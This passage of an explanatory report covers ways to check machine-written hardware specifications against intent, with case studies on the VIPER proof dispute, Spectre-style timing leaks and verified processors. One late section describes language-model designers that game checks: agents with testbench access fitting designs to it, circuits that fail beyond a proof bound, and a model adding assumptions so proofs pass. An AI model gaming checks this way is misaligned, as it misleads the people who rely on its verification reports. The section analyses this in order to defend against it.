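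For a proof, it matters whether two models that are both wrong make the same mistake, because two different misreadings of a request would usually make the proof fail, and somebody would notice. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this by combining how often two models are both wrong with how often they then give the same answer. Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the danger of shared mistakes, because they offer only a few wrong answers, while a person or model can misread a long requirement in many ways. But when a requirement leaves a single yes-or-no question open, such as whether clear has priority, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong make the same mistake.

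It isn't clear whether the problem will shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even across developers. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures on code. The studies measured different things, and neither included circuits. For now, using a different model for the specification seems a worthwhile precaution, though nobody can calculate its benefit for a particular design.

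### Using disagreement to find open questions

No choice of models can supply information that the request leaves out. Models from several companies might well all let clear take priority over counting in the event counter, since that is a common hardware convention. If the person wants to count every lost packet, all of these circuits would be wrong, and their agreement would make it look as if the request had specified that priority.

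Disagreement is more useful here, and a team can induce it. Li, Mandell and Pan prompted their model to list the behaviours that a contract left open and then produce five deliberately varied designs. On each of the eight ambiguous benchmark problems, at least two of the five designs behaved differently from each other. The model had to generate designs from other readings of the contract instead of only the most likely one, but independent models were not needed, since all the designs came from one framework.

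An equivalence checker can then give a concrete example of the difference, such as a tick on which event and clear arrive together. The person who asked for the counter can say what the count should be in that case without reading either design.

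## Ways to compare a generated specification with intent

No algorithm can decide from the texts alone whether a specification matches intent. Suppose two people send the same one-line request for the event counter but want different counts when event and clear arrive together. A checker given that request and a specification that requires 0 has the same input for both people, so it will give the same verdict and be wrong for one of them. Old designs or product notes might help, but they don't settle every case either.

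Two papers on software conclude that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct: *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) and *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026). The methods below are therefore all partial. They compare the specification with something available, such as other designs made from the same request, a few worked examples, or a person's answer to a question.

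### Designs that disagree

Disagreement between designs can expose an open question, as the stepwise-refinement study showed. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* uses it to measure ambiguity and then tries to remove the ambiguity. Its framework, Layered Formal Guidance, has three layers:

1. A language model turns the written requirement into assertions, translates them back into plain sentences, and adds those sentences to the requirement.
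2. The model writes RTL from the longer requirement, and a model checker compares the RTL with the assertions.
3. If an assertion fails, the model studies the counterexample and decides whether the RTL, the requirement or the assertion is at fault. It revises whichever it blames, and the check runs again. In the experiments, each design got one such round.

One of the tasks is a circuit that divides a 16-bit number by an 8-bit one. The request describes long division but doesn't specify that the remainder must be smaller than the divisor, or what should happen when the dividend is smaller than the divisor. The added sentences cover both, but one about matching the widths of the operands led the model to cut the partial remainder to eight bits, although long division sometimes needs nine at that point. After an assertion failed, the framework clarified the sentence and repaired the circuit.

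The researchers generated ten designs for each of five hard tasks and counted the distinct behaviours among them:

| Requirement | Distinct behaviours per task | Designs that passed the official check, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 to 9 | 0 to 6 |
| With the added rules | 1 to 3 | 5 to 10 |
| After one round of repair | 1 | 10 |

The behaviour counts come from sampled simulation runs, so two designs that match on those runs could still differ on other inputs. The change is still large, and for these five tasks the designs converged on the correct behaviour.

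That last part depended on the quality of the rules. All ten designs for a task received the same rules, so they would have settled on whatever the rules required. Suppose the model had derived the rule "an event during a clear still counts" for the event counter. All ten designs would set the count to 1 and satisfy the matching assertion, and the number of behaviours would fall to one. Convergence is a sign that the requirement has become clear, but a clear requirement can still be wrong. The experiment had an official check that could detect a wrong requirement, but a new circuit has none.

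Designs can also agree on the wrong behaviour without any added rules. Councilman and colleagues asked six language models for a program in Ansible, a language for managing remote computers, with the request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". They wanted the file copied from one place to another on the remote machine. All six wrote code that copies the file from the controlling machine to the remote one, perhaps because Ansible's copy command does that by default. Counting the different behaviours among these programs would have made the request look unambiguous.

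Results were much weaker on larger designs. The researchers also tried 38 tasks from OR1200, an open-source processor, and nine from a floating-point unit. The table gives the share of individual designs that passed the official checks for two of the five models:

| Model and task set | Original requirement | With the added rules | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, processor | 12.2% | 29.3% | 40.2% |
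| DeepSeek-V4, floating point | 5.6% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4, processor | 31.6% | 45.9% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4, floating point | 12.2% | 22.2% | 43.3% |

The method helped every time, but with GPT-5.4, the strongest model, 37% of the processor designs and 57% of the floating-point designs still failed. Repair made GPT-5.4 more consistent on processor tasks that it could already solve, but the number of tasks in which all ten designs failed stayed at 10 of 38. Either a misreading built into the assertions or tasks that are too hard for the model would produce this pattern.

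The paper doesn't report how many designs satisfied every generated assertion but failed the official check, so we can't tell how often these assertions accept a wrong circuit. Some of the failures must be designs that still violated an assertion after the single round of repair, and we can learn little about the specification from those.

A team can generate several specifications instead of several circuits and compare them. Gupte and Ramesh (2025), in *Towards Autoformalization of LLM-generated Outputs for Requirement Verification*, tried this at General Motors with requirements for cars. A language model translated a rule about seat-belt reminders twice. In one version "vehicle in motion" became a true-or-false value, and in the other it became a number. Both are reasonable, but a prover can't compare the two versions until somebody states how the variables are related. In their experiments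 people did this matching by hand, and it took longer than any other step. This matching should be easier for circuits, where both specifications can refer to the same named inputs and outputs.

### Round trips

Other methods translate a formal description into ordinary language and back. If the new formal version is equivalent to the original, the ordinary-language text presumably contained the necessary information.

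Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FSM*, used a round trip to build a benchmark of state machines, circuits that move between named states according to their inputs:

1. A program draws a random graph of states and transitions.
2. GPT-5 invents a plausible purpose for the graph, such as a controller that reads flash memory, and writes the machine into a structured file. One program confirms that the file still has the same graph, and another turns it into RTL.
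3. GPT-5 describes the machine in ordinary language.
4. A model reads the description and reconstructs the structured file.
5. Yosys compares the RTL from the two files, and the researchers discard the description if they differ.

Of 1,411 machines that had kept the right graph, 1,085 passed the comparison. The pass rate fell from 95.7% for the smallest machines to 62.4% for the largest, so even a capable model often left out or changed something when it described a large state machine. People then read 20 of the descriptions that passed and found nothing wrong, but a sample of 20 is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 14%.

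A successful round trip shows only that one reader recovered the behaviour from the text, which may still allow other behaviours. Suppose a model describes the intended counter as "counts events up to three, then holds; clear returns the count to zero". Another model assumes that clear takes priority, as is conventional, and rebuilds the intended counter. The equivalence check passes even though the description, like the original request, leaves that priority unspecified.

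*SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing RTL, which often has no up-to-date documentation. A model writes a description of the circuit, the same model rebuilds RTL from the description alone, and an equivalence checker compares the two circuits. If they differ, the system gives the counterexample only to the step that writes the description, because it could reveal missing details to the step that rebuilds the circuit.

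In one example, the circuit counts from 0 to 999 and has a synchronous reset, which takes effect only at a clock tick. The model's first description called the reset asynchronous. The circuit rebuilt from that description reset immediately, and the checker found a moment when the original still held 10 and the rebuilt circuit held 0. The model corrected the description, and the next comparison succeeded.

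A comparison can fail even when the description is good, because the model may misread it while rebuilding the circuit. The system retries the reconstruction a few times before attributing the failure to the description, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Chang and colleagues also list the checker's fixed depth limit among the things that can block useful feedback on harder designs.

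They measure the quality of such descriptions with the RTL reconstruction score from *Assessing Large Language Models in Generating RTL Design Specifications* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The score is the share of descriptions from which a strong model, GPT-5 Codex, can rebuild a circuit that passes the benchmark's testbench. With counterexamples as feedback, DeepSeek-V3.1's score on VerilogEval rose from 86.5% to 94.0%.

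Huang and colleagues compared reconstruction with a simpler method, in which a language model reads the generated description next to the benchmark's own and rates their similarity. The results below are for descriptions that GPT-5 Codex wrote for the benchmark RTLLM:

| Instructions for writing the description | Similarity according to a model | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe the code in a few sentences" (paraphrased) | 94.0% | 42% |
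| Analyse the circuit, fill in a template, check the result | 93.6% | 76% |

The similarity rating hardly moved while the share of usable descriptions nearly doubled, and one case shows why. The benchmark's text required an asynchronous reset, but the generated text said that the reset is synchronised with the clock and also takes effect immediately. The judging model rated this contradictory text 0.9 out of 1. A reader can easily skim over such details, but building a circuit requires settling them. The model that had to build one from this text chose a synchronous reset, and the circuit failed.

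Both kinds of round trip need a formal description that people already accept. In LLM-FSM it is the state machine, and in SpecLoop it is the old circuit. Someone with a new requirement has neither. The team could start the loop from the machine-written specification, but the loop would then test only whether the translation is consistent. If the specification wrongly requires a count of 1 after a simultaneous event and clear, an accurate description will include that error, and an accurate translation back will reproduce it. The loop can't expose the misreading because it happened before the loop began.

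### A model as the judge

A team with no formal starting point can still translate the generated specification into ordinary language and compare it with the written requirement. The cheapest judge for that comparison is another language model.

*SpecAlign* (Imperial and Zheng, 2026) checks assertions against the design document. A model restates each assertion as a sentence. GPT-5 then compares the sentence with the document three times, and a majority vote decides whether the document supports the assertion, contradicts it or does not settle it. Assertions judged to contradict the document go back for rewriting, for up to three rounds.

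In their opening example, a model wrote an assertion that the clock signal has a known value whenever it rises. Checking only whether the assertion can be proved would not reveal that it is useless because it can't fail.

Imperial and Zheng also ran a set of assertions through JasperGold, a commercial model checker, on a circuit that they treated as correct. The numbers of assertions were:

| Judge's label | Proved | Refuted |
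|---|---|---|
| Supported by the document | 55 | 23 |
| Contradicted | 46 | 43 |
| Unknown | 51 | 63 |

Imperial and Zheng emphasise the 46 assertions that the tool proved and the judge rejected, as evidence that a proof doesn't make an assertion meaningful. The table only partly supports this, because it doesn't break the 46 down by cause. Some may be empty or badly scoped, like the one about the clock. Others may be mistakes by the judge, which evidently made some, since Imperial and Zheng attribute the 23 assertions that the judge supported and the tool refuted to misclassification. In other cases the document and the circuit may really disagree, as they did in OpenTitan.

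The labels are also a little uncertain. The judge's instructions, as printed in the paper, allow two answers instead of three. Under them, the judge must count an assertion as contradictory if it is vacuous, too weak or too strong, and choose "supported" when in doubt.

For a circuit that connects two buses, the rewriting reduced the number of contradictory assertions from 148 to zero. The number of supported assertions rose by 58, and the other 90 ended up as unknown. The rewriting was based on GPT-5's judgments, and GPT-5 also scored the result, so the zero means that it found no more contradictions, which doesn't establish whether the new assertions are better. The "unknown" group (376 of 442 assertions at the end) is probably the more useful output, because it contains everything that the model asserted without support in the document, which a person most needs to check.

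Judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve language models as reviewers of RTL. The models rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct circuits. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict instead of after it removed much of this over-rejection. Some of the correct verdicts rested on false claims about the circuit. The reviewers also looked safer on artificial mutants than on a more realistic mix of bugs, most of which came from real failures of language models. These results are for circuits, but if a judge of assertions behaves the same way, an engineer will spend much of the day on false alarms.

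SpecAlign judges assertions one at a time, so it cannot detect missing ones. A specification with one correct assertion would get a perfect score. This limits SpecAlign more than the quality of its judge does.

### Examples with known answers

People who can't write a formal specification can often say what should happen in a particular case. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses such examples to test the specification itself. The paper deals with software written in the language Dafny, but the idea isn't specific to software.

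Each example consists of an input i and an expected output o. A specification φ gets two scores:

```
correct:       φ(i, o) holds for every example
completeness:  altered examples (i, o′) that φ rejects
               ÷ all altered examples
```

An altered example keeps the input and changes the output to something wrong. A good specification accepts all the real examples and rejects the altered ones. Dafny's prover checks each example against the specification, so the method also works for specifications that a program can't execute directly, such as statements about all elements of a list.

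One task was to find the elements that two lists share. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10 the answer is 4 and 5. GPT-4's specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. It accepts the right answer and rejects 6. But it also accepts 4 alone or 5 alone, because it doesn't require the result to contain all the shared elements. Its completeness score was 0.6. Human experts had labelled this specification "strong", the best of their three grades.

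Lahiri's tool could process 64 of 153 specifications, each with three examples and up to five altered outputs per example. The scores mostly agreed with the experts' labels, but some disagreements revealed errors. At least two more specifications labeled "strong" turned out to be too weak. One was meant to define the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a million would usually satisfy it. In three other cases, the examples were wrong because somebody had miscopied them, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

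*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) takes a similar approach, also with Dafny. It uses test cases to check the specification before any program runs, and reports that they are effective at exposing incomplete specifications.

Altered examples come from the person who supplied the answers, whereas mutants come from the circuit and may share its mistakes. Suppose the person writes "count is 1, event and clear arrive together, next count is 0". A specification that counts the event requires the next count to be 1, so it rejects this correct example, which exposes the misreading.

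Changing an example's answer to a wrong one can also reveal omissions. If the example "count is 1, no input, next count is 1" is changed so that the next count is 2, the five assertions that killed all four mutants of the counter still accept it, because none of them covers an idle tick. Examples can expose a bad assumption as well. If the model wrote an assumption that clear arrives only when the count is 3, the example with a clear at 1 violates it, and a tool can report this.

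The counter needs only 16 examples for complete coverage. For a larger circuit, examples cover only some of the cases and have the same weaknesses as a testbench, and people don't write examples for cases they haven't thought of. The prover is also a limitation, as Lahiri reports trouble with specifications that define something recursively or claim that a number with a certain property exists.

### Questions for the person

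A tool can choose the examples so that the person only has to supply the answers. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system of this kind that he and colleagues developed for software. A language model generates several candidate programs and some tests. The system looks for a test on which the candidates give different results and asks the user whether the test's expected result is right. The user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined", and each answer eliminates some candidates.

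One question about the request "find the shared elements from two lists" was whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. Answering "no" establishes that the result shouldn't contain duplicates, which the user may never have considered.

In a study with 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged whether AI-generated code was right in 40% of cases without TiCoder and 84% with it. The improvement is large, though the group was small and the tasks came from benchmarks. Plain review was unreliable even for professionals reading short programs, and TiCoder's questions reduced their errors but did not eliminate them.

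For circuits, a trace from an equivalence checker can serve as the question. A tool could present one for the counter like this:

| Tick | Event | Clear | Count in version 1 | Count in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | low | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | high | high | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | low | low | 0 | 2 |

The person can choose one version, or reject both because the last count should be 1. Without the option to reject both, the tool could push the person towards one of two mistakes. If all the candidates share a misreading, no trace distinguishes them and the tool does not prompt the person.

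The wording of a question also matters. *ClarifySTL* (2026) uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how physical systems behave over time. It generates several candidate formulas for an ambiguous requirement, translates them back into ordinary language, and bases its question on the differences between the translations. This produced better questions than asking a model to compare the formulas directly. The judges were three graduate students, each with at least two years' experience of writing such formulas, so it is less certain that a customer would find the questions clear.

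In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), an agent asks questions before any formal text is written. It reads a programming task, looks for open choices, asks at most three or at most ten questions, and writes a more precise requirement. A model then translates that requirement into Lean. The translation can still be wrong even if the requirement is right, so it needs checking too. In this experiment, the answers could convey details of the benchmark's reference specification. In a real project, they have to come from a person who knows what the circuit is for, because a second model answering for that person would only provide another interpretation of the request.

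### Specifications that people can read

Examples and questions cover only individual cases, so someone has to read the specification to approve it as a whole. The person whose approval matters may not be able to read Lean or SystemVerilog.

Councilman and colleagues designed a formal language for such readers. Their system, Astrogator, checks Ansible programs against a "formal query", which looks like slightly stilted English but has an exact meaning. For example:

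```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
  to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word "remote" settles the question that the six models got wrong. The language also hides technical details a user can't be expected to know. For the query "install numpy", a trusted knowledge base supplies the package name, which differs between operating systems. Without the knowledge base, a user could approve a query with the wrong name.

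Over 21 tasks, Astrogator confirmed 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure how well it compares programs with queries. The whole guarantee depends on users noticing when a query is wrong, which the figures don't measure. The design also includes a step where the user approves a list of anything the program does that the query didn't specify, such as installing another program first. The evaluation skipped this step and accepted any program that satisfied the query.

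A similar language for circuits could include sentences like "clear has priority over event" or "the sender keeps the data unchanged until the receiver takes it". The tool would supply the one-tick delay that language models have left out of the second rule, much as Astrogator supplies package names. Ansible suits this approach well, though, because its tasks use a limited set of actions on files, users and packages. Circuits that follow common protocols have a similarly limited vocabulary, but a new controller may need concepts that nobody has defined yet, and someone would have to check those definitions too.

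The software studies give some reason to doubt that people reliably spot a wrong specification. The experts who graded the Dafny specifications had time, knew the language and were looking for weaknesses, yet they passed one that accepts an incomplete list because it uses `==>` ("implies") instead of `<==>` ("if and only if"). The error is easy to see once somebody points out that the result 4 would be acceptable, so readers would probably catch more errors if a tool showed them a few surprising behaviours that the specification allows.

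### Effort and coverage

The methods demand different things from people, and they find different members of the family of faults described earlier (omission, triviality, vacuity, wrong assumptions and misreading):

| Method | What people have to do | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing several designs | Decide the cases in which they differ | Open points in the requirement, some misreadings | A misreading that all the designs share |
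| Round trip | Supply an accepted circuit or state machine | Omissions and errors in a description of it | Faults in the starting point |
| Model as judge | Review the assertions it rejects or can't place | Conflicts with the document, some trivial or vacuous assertions | Omissions, and anything the document leaves open |
| Examples with altered answers | Write down expected results | Misreadings, omissions, triviality, some wrong assumptions | Cases without an example |
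| Questions about traces | Answer a few short questions | Misreadings on which the candidates differ | A misreading that all the candidates share |
| Reading the specification | Read and understand all of it | Any choice that the text makes explicit | Often omissions and small errors of notation |

Reading the specification is the only one of these methods that covers everything in it, but it quickly becomes impractical. In SpecAlign, the bus circuit has a 12-page design document and 442 assertions. An engineer who spent two minutes on each assertion would need almost 15 hours, and would still have to consider what is missing.

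Examples find the widest range of faults for a moderate amount of work, but they depend on somebody thinking of the right cases. Designs that disagree can suggest those cases, so the two methods work well together. In TiCoder, user-approved tests stayed in use as regression tests, which the program has to pass again after every change. An answer about what the counter should do when event and clear occur together could likewise be used to test every later version of the counter and its specification.

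## What a claim of verification entitles people to trust

Customers usually hear only that a circuit was "verified", however carefully a team has checked it and its specification. In the early 1990s that word led to a lawsuit over VIPER, a British microprocessor, even though people had written both its design and its specification.

### VIPER and its four descriptions

Three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence, designed VIPER for uses where a fault could kill people, such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. They kept it simple so that people could reason about it. It had few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it stopped when it detected an error.

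The designers described it at four levels. The top level specified how each instruction changes the registers and memory. The second, the major-state machine, split each instruction into a sequence of events. The third, the block model, showed the main units, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit. The fourth consisted of logic gates. A complete proof would have had to connect all four levels.

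The laboratory hired Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, to do the upper part of this work with a theorem prover. NASA later commissioned a review of the whole chain, which Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt carried out. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found the following:

| Link | What people had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
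| Top level to major-state machine | Cohn completed a machine-checked proof | Any connection to the other links |
| Top level to block model | Cohn worked out what the block model does for every instruction | A proof that these results match the top level |
| Block model to gates | The designers simulated more than 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case, and one for the whole arithmetic unit |

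The completed mechanised proof took six months and more than a million inference steps, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), whereas one of the designers had proved the same link by hand in three weeks. The mechanised proof also exposed errors that the hand proof had missed. For example, the major-state machine checked for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched.

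But the proof did not check the arithmetic unit's results, though a buyer might suppose it did. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) explains that both levels represented the unit by the same expression, so the proof never had to evaluate it and would have held even if the unit got every sum wrong.

The top-level specification also omitted some of the features that made VIPER attractive for dangerous jobs. It did not cover resetting the processor or stopping it when the memory failed to respond, so the proofs assumed that neither happened. According to the informal description, the processor stops when an addition overflows, but the formal description never defined signed numbers, so nobody could have proved that the processor detects overflow correctly.

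### What the advertisements claimed

Cohn quoted promotional material for the VIPER chip that offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another advertisement said that the gate-level design had been proven to conform to the specification. Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near the gate level and wrote that the second statement could be called false, depending on what "proven" meant. MacKenzie reports that *New Scientist* went further and called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip".

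Cohn's objection went beyond the unfinished links. Logic applies to descriptions, whereas an intention is in the designers' minds and a chip is a physical object. Verification therefore relates two models, and no proof can show that one matches the intention or that the other matches the chip. VIPER's formal descriptions contained errors that the designers had not intended, and the manufactured chips did not have those errors, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. Chips were already being made when the proof work on the major-state machine began.

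Cohn also made a mistake of the kind that now worries people who use autoformalisation. The block model came partly as a diagram, and turning it into logic took some guesswork. Cohn's first version swapped two line names. The theorem prover derived plausible results from this version, and Cohn found the error only later, by unsystematic inspection. The project's own retrospective, *VIPER project*, put most of the problems at the boundaries between descriptions, including the boundary between the English text and the formal specification.

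The dispute became public in 1990. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, circulated a *Computer Weekly* article about Teknis, an Australian company that was building a control system for railway crossings around VIPER. Eighteen months into the work, Teknis learned of the critical reports and threatened to sue for misrepresentation. The Ministry replied that it was "a matter of interpretation of the words" used to describe the chip's dependability. Charter Technologies, which sold VIPER tools under licence, said it had not seen Cohn's 1988 report until mid-1989.

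Charter took the Ministry to the High Court in January 1991. Part of its complaint was that the Ministry had misrepresented VIPER by claiming a proof. The Ministry contested the case, and Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof. MacKenzie notes that VIPER was also too slow and simple for many uses, so the disputed claim may not explain Charter's losses.

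Nobody had found a fault in the VIPER chips. Brock and Hunt agreed that engineers had simulated and checked the design extensively, and concluded only that it "has not been formally verified". John Kershaw, who led the project, accepted in a foreword to their report that more remained to be done. Martyn Thomas, head of a software company, was among those who defended a looser use of the word "proof". He argued that if only fully formal derivations count, most of mathematics is unproven. That may be fair to mathematicians, but buyers need to know which kind of proof they are getting. A British defence standard of 1991 distinguished formal proof from "rigorous argument" and ranked formal proof higher.

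### A correct processor that leaks secrets

Even if VIPER's proof had been complete at every link, it would have covered only what the top-level specification describes. Spectre, a family of weaknesses disclosed in 2018, showed how much a respected specification can leave out.

Programmers rely on an instruction-set specification, such as RISC-V's, which defines how each instruction changes the registers and memory. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives a usual definition of correctness for simple processors: the registers and memory must agree with the specification each time the processor completes an instruction, and must not change at any other time. The specification leaves out how long an instruction takes so that designers can make faster processors that run the same programs.

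Many processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, and the registers and memory are as they should be. But the discarded work may have changed what is in the cache, a small fast memory, which affects how long later instructions take. Timing can therefore depend on secret data that the program, as written, never uses, even though the processor meets its specification.

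Verkor's agent compared a processor with the simulator Spike. Such a test would not reveal this leak, no matter how many programs it included, because the leak isn't a mismatch in any value it compares.

Hardware alone cannot prevent secrets from leaking through timing. Reineke gives the example of a program that waits one second or 100 seconds depending on a secret, and so reveals the secret on any reasonable processor. The specification therefore has to divide responsibility between the hardware and the software. A leakage contract does this by listing the information that timing may reveal for each kind of instruction.

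Reineke illustrates the idea with a small processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, unless the divisor is 0 or 1, when it takes one. The instruction set requires 6 ÷ 7 to give 0 and 6 ÷ 1 to give 6, but it allows either duration. Someone who times a division can therefore tell whether the divisor is 0 or 1. A suitable contract specifies that every division reveals its divisor. Programmers must then keep secrets out of divisors, and hardware designers must ensure that timing depends only on the divisor. A later version of the processor that also ran faster for some dividends would break the contract while still conforming to the instruction set.

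This contract is stricter on programmers than it needs to be, because it treats the divisor's whole value as exposed, although timing reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. The extra strictness is somewhat inconvenient but doesn't reduce security.

### Proving that timing depends only on public data

Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, prove that a processor keeps such a contract. Their processor works on several instructions at once, guesses the outcome of branches, and handles interrupts and communication with other devices. In the simplest case, without interrupts, the property is this, for all public data p and any two secrets s₁ and s₂:

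```
if    contract(n, p, s₁) = contract(n, p, s₂)   for every n, s₁, s₂
then  timing(m, p, s₁)   = timing(m, p, s₂)     for every m, s₁, s₂
```

Here `contract` is everything the contract allows a program to reveal in its first n instructions, and `timing` is what an observer sees on the processor's wires in the first m clock cycles. If `contract` is the same for every secret, `timing` must be too. Instructions that the processor starts by mistake and then discards do not appear in `contract`, because they aren't part of the program's execution as the instruction set defines it. If they make `timing` depend on a secret, the processor violates this requirement.

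Interrupts make the problem harder. An instruction set often lets the processor choose which instruction to finish before responding to an interrupt. If the processor used a secret to make that choice, it would reveal the secret, yet every individual run would still satisfy the specification because each choice is allowed. Lau and colleagues prevent this by requiring the choice to be a function of public information. The designer can use any such function, but the proof has to show that one exists.

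The proof is written in the theorem prover Rocq and combined with a second proof about software. A verified program analyses code and accepts it only if the information that the contract exposes does not depend on secrets. Together, the two proofs show that when the encryption program Salsa20 runs on this processor, its cycle-by-cycle timing reveals nothing secret.

The final theorem no longer mentions the contract. If the contract had wrongly omitted the divisor from the information that divisions reveal, the hardware proof would have failed for a processor like Reineke's. If the contract had listed too much, the software proof might have failed for a harmless program. Neither mistake could have produced a false theorem about the program and the processor together. People therefore don't have to trust the contract, but they still have to judge the final theorem, including what it counts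 as secret and what it assumes an observer can see.

The team could make a machine-written intermediate specification safer in the same way if they can prove a property of the larger system that uses the circuit. For the event counter, a proof that a network monitor reports the right number of lost packets would fail if the counter's specification allowed an event to be dropped during a clear. The team would then need to check the monitor's specification just as carefully, but the monitor's users may understand it better than the counter's.

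### Honest mistakes and designs that are fitted to the check

The errors discussed so far have been accidental, but a designer, whether a person or a machine, might also intend to deceive. A language model trained or repeatedly prompted to pass a check can produce similarly misleading designs without intending to, because the process keeps whatever passes. In the stepwise-refinement study, agents with access to the official testbench produced such designs.

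How much a passed test shows depends on how the design was produced. A run of 5,000 random tests has a more than 99% chance of catching a fault that shows up on one input in 1,000, but less than one chance in 10¹⁵ of catching a fault that shows up on only one input in 2⁶⁴. Even accidental faults can be that rare, but with honest designers a team can use past experience to estimate how often this happens. The team can't use that experience to make the same estimate for a design that a person or a training process selected because it passes.

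Bounded proofs have the same problem. Most careless mistakes show up long before the 32-bit counter would wrap. But if the designer knows the bound, or has been rewarded for passing at that depth, there is little reason to assume that the circuit behaves correctly just beyond it.

A full proof does not depend on the designer's motives, since it covers every allowed input for any length of time, but how much it protects depends on what the team has proved. The five assertions about the event counter killed all four mutants but leave three idle cases open. Each of these cases can lead to any of four counts, so 64 different tables satisfy the assertions, and only one is the intended counter. A circuit with extra registers could also change its idle behaviour over time. An honest engineer would probably write the intended version without being told, but an optimiser rewarded for small circuits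 would choose whichever version is smallest.

An equivalence proof against the intended counter allows only one of the 64 tables. The proof fails if any extra behaviour changes the count at any tick, under any sequence of inputs, even if the reviewers never thought of that behaviour. This is the main reason to prefer a trusted reference when the designer is not trusted.

A claim of verification covers only the outputs that were compared. An output that the reference lacks may go unchecked, as may power consumption and anything that happens between clock ticks. Comparing the outputs at every tick constrains their timing, but a transactional check does not constrain the outputs at the ticks during an operation. The circuit may also do anything on inputs that the assumptions exclude.

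A list of properties can still be the better choice for a particular danger. A processor that is equivalent to a leaky old one will leak too, while Granite's theorem rules out a class of leaks in any processor that satisfies it. For an untrusted design, a team would ideally prove equivalence for the ordinary behaviour and specific theorems for the properties that the reference doesn't guarantee.

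None of this helps if the designer also controls the check. A model that is rewarded for passing may add whichever assumption makes the proof succeed. People, or at least a separate process that isn't rewarded for a pass, should therefore set the specification, the assumptions and the list of outputs before the designer starts. The designer should not be able to edit them. The team that improved the BOOM processor applied this rule to its simulations.

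### What a usable claim states

Cohn proposed that anyone who calls a system verified should say which features the specification leaves out, how detailed the models are, and what the proof assumes about initial states and normal operation. These assumptions are explicit in the formal theorem, but informal summaries tend to omit them, and most buyers read only the summary.

For machine-written designs, a claim of verification also has to state who or what wrote the specification and whether the same author wrote the circuit. VIPER's buyers could assume that people had written its specification. The claim should identify the exact version of the design, since VIPER's proofs and chips came from different documents. It should also list the properties for which the tool reached no verdict, because a summary that mentions only the proved ones suggests there were no others.

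Granite comes out well when its claim is set against such a list:

| A claim should state | Granite's answer |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the specification | The researchers, in the style of an existing formal model of RISC-V |
| What the proof assumes | One clock, a single thread of execution and instruction memory that programs cannot change; for secrecy, also a program that keeps secrets out of what the contract exposes |
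| Which outputs it covers | The signals that the processor exchanges with the outside world, at every clock cycle |
| What it leaves out | Power consumption, timing within a cycle and attacks that involve physical access |
| Which verdicts are undetermined | None for the stated theorem, which Rocq has checked in full |
| Which steps to silicon are unproved | Everything after the RTL: synthesis, layout and manufacture |

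A careful reader can find most of these answers in a paragraph of limitations near the start of the paper. The abstract says that, for suitable programs, the result "conclusively rules out information leakage" through known and unknown timing channels. That is accurate for timing measured in whole cycles on the processor as described in RTL. Somebody who dropped those qualifications and the restriction to suitable programs would repeat VIPER's mistake. The processor also supports only a small selection of RISC-V instructions, so the theorem does not cover commercial processors with several cores.

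CktFormalizer's stepwise pilot would look very different on the same list. A language model wrote both texts, 11 of the 30 designs had no proof, and the translation into SystemVerilog was unproved. A buyer who heard only that the designs came "with machine-checked proofs" would probably assume that much more had been verified.

A good claim can also be short. For the event counter it might read: "An engineer wrote the reference. A tool proved that version 12 of the RTL gives the same count as the reference at every tick after reset, for all events and clears. Nobody has checked the netlist." A customer who needs to count events during a clear could then ask what the reference does in that case.

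### Where people still approve designs

Vendors' definitions of autonomy leave open who makes several decisions. Even Cadence's highest level doesn't establish who approves the specification or who decides whether the evidence justifies paying for manufacture.

In the examples companies and researchers have described, people usually review the work at one of those two ends. Google's TPU designers, for instance, confirmed AlphaEvolve's finished change, and the stepwise-refinement framework lets an engineer review the contract before the model starts on the design. Verkor's developers described human review as the main bottleneck, which suggests that companies will face pressure to reduce it.

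An engineer who approves the specification can easily correct a misreading before any circuit depends on it. Once the design is finished, the engineer approving it has little chance of noticing that the specification requires the wrong thing, because the proofs and coverage figures all depend on the specification being right. If a company can do only one careful review, the specification is probably the better place for it, provided that whoever approves the finished design at least sees the assumptions and the undetermined properties.

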